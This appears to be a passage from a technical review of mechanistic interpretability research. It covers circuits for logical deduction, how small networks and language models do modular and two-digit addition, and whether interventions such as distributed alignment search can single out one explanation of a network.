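The models in these experiments had to settle on an answer, or at least its first letter, before writing anything. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), Nguyen, Dang and Inoue instead study models that write out a chain of deductions. For example, if J, K and L are known and Rule 3 is "If L then N", the model writes that it is using L, then Rule 3, then writes the conclusion N and lists N as a known fact. In each step, the models were least confident when choosing a fact, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule.

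For each decision, the researchers built pairs of prompts with different correct choices. To study the choice of rule, for example, they moved the content of Rule 3 to Rule 2, so that the model should write "2" where it had written "3". They then copied each head's output from the original run into the altered one and ranked the heads by how much of the original preference this restored. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single head restored about 30 per cent of the preference for the right rule.

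Patching the top 30 of Llama's 1,024 heads (about 3 per cent) at the token just before the decision restored nearly all of the preference when the model was choosing a fact or a rule, and 60 to 85 per cent when it was deciding whether to add another fact. The researchers found similar results with equivalent shares of heads in the other models, and with the steps phrased in ordinary English. The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and most sets of them restored much less. The researchers suspect that many heads carry the same information, so no small set is enough.

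Removing the most important heads for all three decisions, again about 3 per cent of the total, reduced the accuracy of individual steps to almost zero on the artificial problems. Removing random heads from the same layers reduced accuracy far less. On two existing sets of logic problems, the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 fell to 35 per cent (ProntoQA) and 41 per cent (ProofWriter). The model still wrote steps in the right format and kept its list of known facts up to date, but it drew the wrong conclusions. The researchers caution that setting the heads' outputs to zero may account for part of the damage.

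In most of these decisions, the model chooses what to look up. Once it has picked L and "If L then N", it can copy the conclusion, N, from the rule. The models' predictions were usually confident at that step, and the study does not trace it. The decision whether to add another fact comes closest to a logical operation, because it depends on whether a rule needs one fact or two together. The top heads also explained this decision least well.

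### Heads that abstract a pattern from examples

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler kind of rule, with a design that separates the rule from the words. Llama3-70B received two examples of a pattern in arbitrary words, such as "cat pen cat" and "sun box sun", followed by an incomplete one, "key hat". In this pattern the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "key". In the other pattern the third word repeats the second. The model got 95 per cent of these problems right.

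The proposed mechanism has three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third word of an example to the earlier word it repeats, and mark the third word with the earlier word's position. Symbolic induction heads in middle layers use these marks to predict which position comes next. Retrieval heads in later layers then copy the word from that position in the incomplete example.

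To test the first two stages, the researchers used a second prompt with the other pattern but the same answer. For example, it might begin with "pen cat cat" and end with "hat key", so the answer is still "key". If copying the outputs of some heads from the second prompt into the first transfers the pattern, the model should repeat the second word of "key hat" and answer "hat". Copying the outputs of certain heads did push the model towards "hat". Neither prompt has that answer on its own, so copying the answer from one run to the other can't explain the result.

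The patching and ablation experiments used only 20 prompts each, and the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still carried some information about the particular words, so the researchers describe the mechanism as approximate. Heads' scores as symbolic induction heads correlated at 0.82 with their scores in Todd and colleagues' test for function vectors. The induction heads therefore seem to supply the same kind of operation signal, but for a rule about repetition rather than truth.

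### Are the circuits specific to logic?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured consistency and specificity for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, picking the right name in a sentence, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. They used five models with two to four billion parameters and 1,000 examples per task. For each example, they kept the 10 per cent of components with the highest estimated effect. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of its examples.

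Patching every component separately would have been too slow, so the researchers estimated the effects of patching in two ways. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a component's activation between two prompts by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in that activation. RelP replaces the gradient with a similar signal that is propagated through the network by different rules.

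| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Single neurons, EAP-IG | Single neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, and circuits of neurons were the reverse. As a control, Li and Subramani removed the same number and type of components at random. Removing the circuit did more harm on most tasks, so the lack of specificity doesn't mean the circuits were unimportant. The main results also held when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

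One reason for the overlap is that these circuits include whole MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and they made up nearly all of the 24 components that EAP-IG selected for each example. Two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so almost any two tasks would have appeared to use the same circuit. This can't be the whole explanation, because specificity was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads made up half to three-quarters of a circuit. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks.

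The results for Boolean logic are hard to interpret. Removing its circuit did little more harm than removing random components. But four of the five models solved only 57 to 72 per cent of the problems, when guessing would give 50 per cent, so there was little successful reasoning for a circuit to explain. The altered prompts could change "or" to "and", but they could also change other parts of the expression, so this experiment doesn't isolate the operator either.

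Hong and colleagues' circuits contain only a few attention heads, and they tested these heads with direct patches, so Li and Subramani's figures don't apply to those circuits. But neither Hong and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how removing the heads they identified affects other tasks. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue tested this with MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions. Removing the heads for all three decisions reduced performance on MMLU much less than on the logic problems, but the effect was not negligible.

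This is some evidence that the heads are specific to logic, but MMLU questions also mostly test knowledge from training, while the logic problems require the model to find facts and rules in a long prompt. A fairer comparison would keep the format and remove the inference, for example by listing people and their cities and asking where one of them lives. If removing the heads did as much harm on that task, their role would be to look things up in the prompt, whether or not the task involves logic.

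## Arithmetic: how far a complete account has been taken

Researchers have traced addition further into the weights than any logical operation. Addition has an exact rule, and they can test a small network on every pair of numbers. The fullest account is of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. The network soon memorised the 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the trained network does.

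### Addition as rotation

The network represents each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. They add up to 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

The activations carry the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and adding two cosines doesn't give the cosine of the sum. The network needs two identities from school trigonometry, where w is the angle of one step:

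cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 7 + 8 they give

cos = (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0

sin = (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1

and the angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which is highest when c is the right answer. For any particular c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can compute this score as a weighted sum. The nonlinear part of the task is the earlier step, which multiplies values that depend on a by values that depend on b.

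A single circle barely separates neighbouring answers. With steps of 30 degrees, 3 scores 1 but 2 and 4 both score 0.87. The network therefore uses several step sizes and adds up the scores. Here is the effect of a second circle with steps of 150 degrees:

| Candidate answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 0 or 6 | 7 or 11 | 8 or 10 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 30 degrees | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
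| Steps of 150 degrees | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now has half the score of the right one. The trained network used five step sizes.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

In an analysis of the weights alone, Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five step sizes, reproduce the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits. The error is below 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size.

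The algorithm also predicts the activations. Along one of the ten directions, the activation should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)), which equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The researchers measured 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is close to 44 cos(w(a + b)). Across the ten directions, the predicted function explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a formula with products of sines and cosines at one step size explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

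When the researchers replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the formula, the network's loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rose by only 3 per cent and its accuracy did not change. Keeping only the neuron activity along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing that activity made the network perform worse than a uniform guess.

The account of how the network computes the sum gives a formula for the amount along a direction on every input, identifies the output weights that use that direction, and shows that the network can do without the rest of the neuron activity. A probe could have found a direction for the sum, and steering along it could have changed the answer, but neither would have established these three things. The account's one gap is that it describes the products of sines and cosines without isolating how the network multiplies them.

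### Clock and pizza

A network can arrange numbers on the same circles but add them with a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, whose attention heads can multiply because each head multiplies a token's contents by a score that also depends on the tokens. It used the rotation method, which the researchers call the clock. The other network, whose attention scores were held constant, also arranged the numbers on circles but used a method they call the pizza.

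The pizza method starts from the average of the two points on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 7 (210 degrees) and 8 (240 degrees) lies in the direction of 225 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, or 3 o'clock again. In general,

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to identify the line closest to the midpoint. This divides the disc into slices, which gives the method its name. The midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, but doubling the angle gives the same answer for both sides. The method needs absolute values instead of products, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

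The pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A pizza network should therefore give the right answer a lower logit as the two numbers get further apart on a circle, whereas distance should make no difference in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that distance makes no difference. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the standard one scored 0.85.

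They also compared how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. Averaging treats the inputs alike, so the two responses should match if a network uses the pizza method. The cosine similarity between the responses was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the standard one. When they reduced the pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

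On single circles, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the pizza network's logits. The clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained 75 per cent. A moderately good fit is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless researchers compare it with the fit of a rival formula. Probing how the network represents its inputs could not have identified the algorithm either, because a probe would find circles in the clock network too.

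When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed one design into the other, networks switched sharply between the two algorithms. Some networks used neither, and others ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) seeks a single abstract description of such variants. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) develops a theory of how two-layer networks arrive at circles from random starting weights.

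*Assign and Add* (2026) extends the task to variables, where a small model has to look up the values of two letters before adding them. Just before the last MLP, the model's activations were similar for problems with the same underlying sum, whether the prompt gave the numbers directly or through variables. This suggests that attention fetches the values and that the model uses one addition circuit for both kinds of problem.

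### Circles for weekdays and months

General language models are not trained specifically to do modular addition, but representing cycles is useful for handling calendars. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In both models, they found groups whose activations lay on a circle, with the days of the week or the months of the year in order.

Placing the days of the week on a circle takes two dimensions. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each day adds about 51 degrees, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, 0.62, and only the sine, 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday, distinguishes them. A direction from the centre towards Tuesday would not represent Tuesday alone, because Monday and Wednesday would also extend 0.62 along it. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into statistically independent parts,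 or into parts that never occur together. The circle meets this definition because the cosine and sine constrain each other. For example, if the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, while Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 weekday and 10 month problems, so having them is not enough for a model to do this arithmetic.

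The researchers intervened on the activation at the token for the starting day. They calculated where a different day should lie on the circle, moved the activation there, and set everything outside the plane to its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer's logits almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. They also moved the activation to points in the plane that no weekday occupies, and Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

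These results show that a two-dimensional representation carries the operand. But the researchers intervened before the model had combined the day with the number of days, so the results don't show whether it adds by rotating around the weekday circle. A 2026 study found that Llama doesn't add this way, and the explanation depends on how models represent ordinary numbers.

### Numbers on a helix

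Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the representation of a number a with nine terms: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places a on a circle, and the period is how far one counts before returning to the same point. The numbers 36 and 46 share a point on the period-10 circle because they have the same last digit, but the linear term a separates them. Combining a circle with this linear term gives a helix.

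The researchers tested the nine-term formula by using it to replace the activation of the first number. In GPT-J, they measured how far each replacement raised the logit of the corresponding sum, at the layer where it worked best:

| What they inserted | Rise in the logit of the sum |
|---|---|
| The whole real activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The same number of directions, chosen for their variance | 6.13 |
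| A polynomial in a | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just anything.

The researchers then traced the addition through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and MLPs from layer 19 onwards turn this helix into logits. About 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80 per cent of prompts when all others stayed at their average values. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the important neurons with fitted combinations of the helix terms, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

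Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. Nanda and colleagues' account has the same gap. The evidence therefore fits any method that ends with a helix for the sum, including a version of the pizza algorithm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer than in GPT-J, possibly because Llama's MLPs have a different design.

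### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models instead do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics". In their example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the inputs, such as an even first number. Each neuron contributes a little, and 158 ends up with the highest total.

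The circuit of attention heads and MLPs that the researchers identified in Llama 3 8B scored 0.96 on a scale where the whole model scores 1. The score is based on the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. In the 16 middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for high scores. For each of the four arithmetic operations, they sorted these 3,200 neurons into categories such as "the result lies in a certain range". A neuron matched a category if the prompts that activated it overlapped sufficiently with those the category's rule predicted, and 91 per cent of the neurons matched at least one.

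Switching off all neurons in one category lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, on the prompts that category should help with, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off just 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the numbers in each prompt, reduced accuracy almost to zero at every training stage examined.

### Which tests separate the two accounts?

Much of this evidence fits both accounts. A neuron that responds to even numbers can be described by a narrow rule or by a wave with period 2. Both accounts predict that removing it will hurt performance most on prompts with even numbers. They differ on whether the middle layers assemble one representation of the sum for later layers to use, or whether many neurons promote answers more or less independently.

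Replacing the last token's activation is a better test, because the outputs of independent rules need not add up to anything that a short formula can describe. In some of GPT-J's layers, replacing it with Kantamneni and Tegmark's nine-term helix for the sum worked better than using a description with 27 directions. They also separated each MLP's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 acted mostly through later components, as one would expect if they prepare a representation of the sum that those components use. From layer 19 onwards, the direct effects were larger. Nikankin and colleagues allow for neurons that prepare information about a single input, but a prepared representation of the sum is more structured than an unordered bag of rules.

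Their figures measure different things, so the account with the higher percentage has not necessarily explained more:

| | Helix | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Studied in most detail | Addition in GPT-J | Four operations in Llama 3 8B |
| What the selected parts can do | 1 per cent of neurons complete 80 per cent of prompts | The circuit scores 0.96 on the right answer's relative logit |
| How well the description fits the neurons | Formulas for their inputs preserve about 75 per cent of performance | 91 per cent of the main neurons match a category |
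| Main gap | How two helices become one | How well the rules alone would predict the answers |

The 0.96 comes from components with their real activations. It shows that the researchers found the right components, but the evidence for the rules comes from the categories and the knockouts.

The accounts most likely describe the same computation at different levels, in which narrow neurons build and read a periodic representation. Later work on months and weekdays showed this in more detail.

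### From August to 14 to February

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They found that the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at the last token, in the MLP of layer 18, and the model uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

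They located it with distributed alignment search. Just before that MLP, swapping the part of the activation that carries the starting month or the number of months changed the answer as predicted more than 95 per cent of the time. Immediately after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the part that carries the answer worked almost every time. A circle for the answer could be read reliably at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it for the addition.

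To identify what the state after the MLP carries, the researchers copied it between tasks. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Swaps into month questions worked about as often as the model normally answers those questions correctly. Copying from the question about August into an ordinary sum produced 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps in this direction succeeded in over 60 per cent of cases and never produced the name of a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model gave different numbers for them, so the state can't carry only the final month.

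Most of that MLP's contribution comes from 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of its total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. When the researchers removed all the other neurons in the MLP, accuracy was still 86 per cent. The 28 fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the plane for its own period. None has a period of 12 or 7, the periods one would expect for months and weekdays.

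Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings, unlike the neurons in GPT-J's simpler MLPs. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one reading mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the number to add. In one neuron, the first reading responds to hours that are multiples of five, and the second to numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Their product responds when both conditions hold, much like an AND gate, and the sum of the hour and the number then also leaves a remainder of 1. This neuron looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics when viewed alone, but it and the others in its group together produce a point at the correct angle on a circle with period 5, as the helix account would predict.

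Llama therefore represents the starting day on a circle but does the sum in base 10, so circular representations of weekdays do not imply circular addition, at least in this model. Part of the mechanism is still unexplained. In ordinary addition, the 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings, so there is no such clean division between the factors. When only these 28 were active, the remaining errors mostly involved two large numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods. Steering the sum along its periodic directions worked only with a push ten times the normal size. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how later layers turn 14 into February.

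### Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. The researchers replace the model's MLPs with a network of more interpretable features, trained to reproduce what the MLPs compute. As in an SAE, only a few features are active at once. For each prompt, the researchers draw a graph of how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer. They then test the graph's predictions by inhibiting or swapping features in the real model.

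For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths:

- One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding "something near 36 to something near 60" leads to one for a sum near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to one for a sum that ends in 5.

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be wrong by several units without changing the answer, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105. The last-digit path works like a memorised addition table, and each entry requires two conditions to hold at once.

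The researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, and it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of that procedure. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the two differ because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but developed its method of adding separately during training. The model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism.

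The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This swap tests a specific entry in the table, since a general disturbance would be unlikely to change only the last digit, and to change it to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9.

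The same table can supply an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows and help the model use the 9 to reach 27. The researchers don't know how the model identifies, in so many settings, when to add or which numbers to add.

Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure covers all kinds of prompt, not just arithmetic, and depends on their own judgement. They also say their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on a smaller model, the replacement network chose the same next token as the original on about half the prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those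 terms. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information reaches the equals sign but not why the attention heads moved it there.

### What remains unexplained as models grow

In the one-layer network, a single circuit does the whole task. Larger models do addition alongside everything else, and the studies cover smaller parts of them. Nanda and colleagues' analysis of the one-layer network took a great deal of manual work, and they expected larger models to require automated methods. Anthropic has automated much of the search for features, but people still have to group them and interpret the graphs.

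The account of addition does not extend to the rest of arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix performed worse than directions chosen for their variance when GPT-J divided by 5, multiplied by 1.5 or solved a simple equation. In Llama 3 8B, about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. McCoy and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-OSS with a formula for the operands, but the multiplication itself still happens in parts of the model that nobody has yet traced.

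How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. GPT-J and the Llama models in these studies read a number such as 36 as one token. Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it needs further steps to combine them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the choice of tokens determines whether periodic representations appear. General language models all show the periodic pattern, but only certain data, architectures, tokens and training methods produce it in a form that a linear classifier can use. Finding the same periods in a new model therefore doesn't show that it adds in the same way.

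## Whether the evidence picks out a single interpretation

Clock and pizza networks both arrange numbers on circles, so researchers needed further predictions to tell the two algorithms apart. Interchange interventions test a proposed algorithm more directly, but rival algorithms can pass this test on the same network. The number that pass depends on which maps from activations to variables the researcher allows.

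### A proof that almost any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for variables with a rotation, which is a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, with a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), under five conditions:

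1. It is possible to list all the inputs one after another, as with all finite texts.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
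5. The network answers every input correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always meet the second, if the arithmetic is exact. The third can fail, because some language models have tokens they can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.

The proof relies on the mixed states that swaps create. Suppose a network computes "A and B", and its activation is a pair of numbers. The researcher defines a map that gives each of the four activations a code:

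| A | B | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | (2, 2) |
| 1 | 0 | (3, 3) |
| 1 | 1 | (4, 4) |

Either number in a code is enough to identify the input, so the first number can stand for any variable. For example, one algorithm might store V = A and then compute "V and B", while another might store W = A XOR B and then compute "B and not W". Both correctly compute "A and B".

If we now copy the first number from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (0, 1), the code becomes (1, 2), and the algorithms predict different outputs. The first has V = 0 and B = 1, so it predicts false, while the second has W = 0 and B = 1, so it predicts true.

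No ordinary run produces the code (1, 2), so the researcher is free to choose which activation it stands for. The researcher can confirm the first algorithm by picking an activation that makes the network answer false, or the second by picking one that makes it answer true. The third condition guarantees that both activations exist. Assigning activations to the other eleven mixed codes in the same way gives either algorithm a perfect score. For larger algorithms, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

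In this example, the map contains the answers to every swap and the network only outputs them. Sutter and colleagues call the construction extreme overfitting because it requires complete knowledge of the network and all its inputs. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Matching algorithms to random networks

Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps and tested them on swaps left out of training. They first used the task with which Geiger and colleagues had introduced DAS, in which a small network decides whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With rotations, the IIA for the two comparisons was high in early layers and fell substantially in the third, but it was close to perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the choice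 of map.

They then tried the same network with random weights. This version can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it. With the most complex map, the best of five attempts reached an IIA above 80 per cent, where chance is about 50.

The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names recur in their original order. The researchers used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learn the task. Nonlinear maps reached perfect or nearly perfect IIA on randomly initialised versions of every size. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully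 trained model.

The held-out swaps were too easy a test because they involved the same names as the training swaps. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear maps had low IIA. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar result in their control for the Alpaca study, where rotations fitted to a random model failed completely on changed prompts. In the task with pairs of objects, the nonlinear map's score for an algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed near 50 per cent, and additional experiments suggested that the map was too small to find it.

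### What linear maps rule out and what they miss

A rotation can't assign outcomes to mixed states one at a time. Once the researcher has chosen a subspace, the activation after a swap is

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. The same P applies to every pair of inputs, so a high score on many varied pairs has to come largely from the way the network's own weights respond. The restriction does not remove all freedom. A rotation of 4,096 numbers has more than eight million adjustable angles, which may help explain why even linear searches sometimes beat chance on random networks. Sutter and colleagues also found cases where a rotation's IIA exceeded the network's accuracy on the task, so a linear map may learn part of the task too.

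However, a linear map can miss a variable that the network uses. Suppose a layer stores two yes-or-no values in one number, x = 2A + B, so that x is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Later neurons can recover B exactly, as ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2). But there is only one direction to swap, and swapping it replaces A and B together. A nonlinear map that separates the two values would let the researcher replace B alone. A low score with rotations can therefore mean either that the variable is absent or that the network stores it in a form that a linear map can't separate.

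Recent experiments suggest that language models can treat different distances along one direction as different things. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards separate tasks but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. If each direction stood for one feature, applying a vector more strongly should produce more of the same feature, and adding two vectors should produce both features. However, Hewitt deliberately searched for vectors with these effects, so they show what later layers can do with a direction, not that models normally store information this way.

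Researchers must therefore choose between maps that may miss nonlinear variables and maps that can fit almost anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers never settled an earlier debate about the same problem with probes, where a complex probe can memorise a property instead of finding it in the activations. In the experiment with names, the rotations' scores followed the model's progress more closely than the nonlinear maps' scores did. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to favour linear representations there, but they can't justify it formally. They advise deciding case by case.

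### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Several explanations can pass even a strict test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a network trained to compute exclusive or, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It was small enough for researchers to check every possible circuit. They found 85 "perfect" circuits, meaning circuits that still gave the right answers after the researchers removed everything else.

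They then interpreted each circuit by assigning logic gates to its neurons, which can often be done in more than one way. For example, a neuron that outputs a + b gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four rows of the truth table. If a researcher counts any output above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, but with a threshold of 1.5 it is an AND gate. The perfect circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

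The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive or and looking for groups of neurons that could carry their variables. Both algorithms reached a perfect IIA, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one way to fit an algorithm. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70 per cent of the network.

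Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had fewer neurons for each gate. The decrease was statistically clear only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which again had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network must contain at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

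These totals exaggerate how many different explanations of a network pass the tests. They count two circuits separately even if they differ by one connection, and they count the same algorithm twice if it is found in two places. Exclusive or also has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves few chances to catch a wrong explanation, while a language model can be tested on millions of sentences. But two different algorithms both reached a perfect IIA, and that result doesn't depend on how explanations are counted.

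Sparsity did not single out one explanation in these networks, so choosing the simplest one would not have settled which interpretation is right. The researchers see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron.

### Does it matter if several explanations are valid?

One reply is that an explanation only needs to predict what the network does and help people control it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* presents this as a reasonable position. Wu and colleagues had partly defended DAS this way, pointing out that its results remain useful for prediction and control even if it misdescribes the mechanism. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

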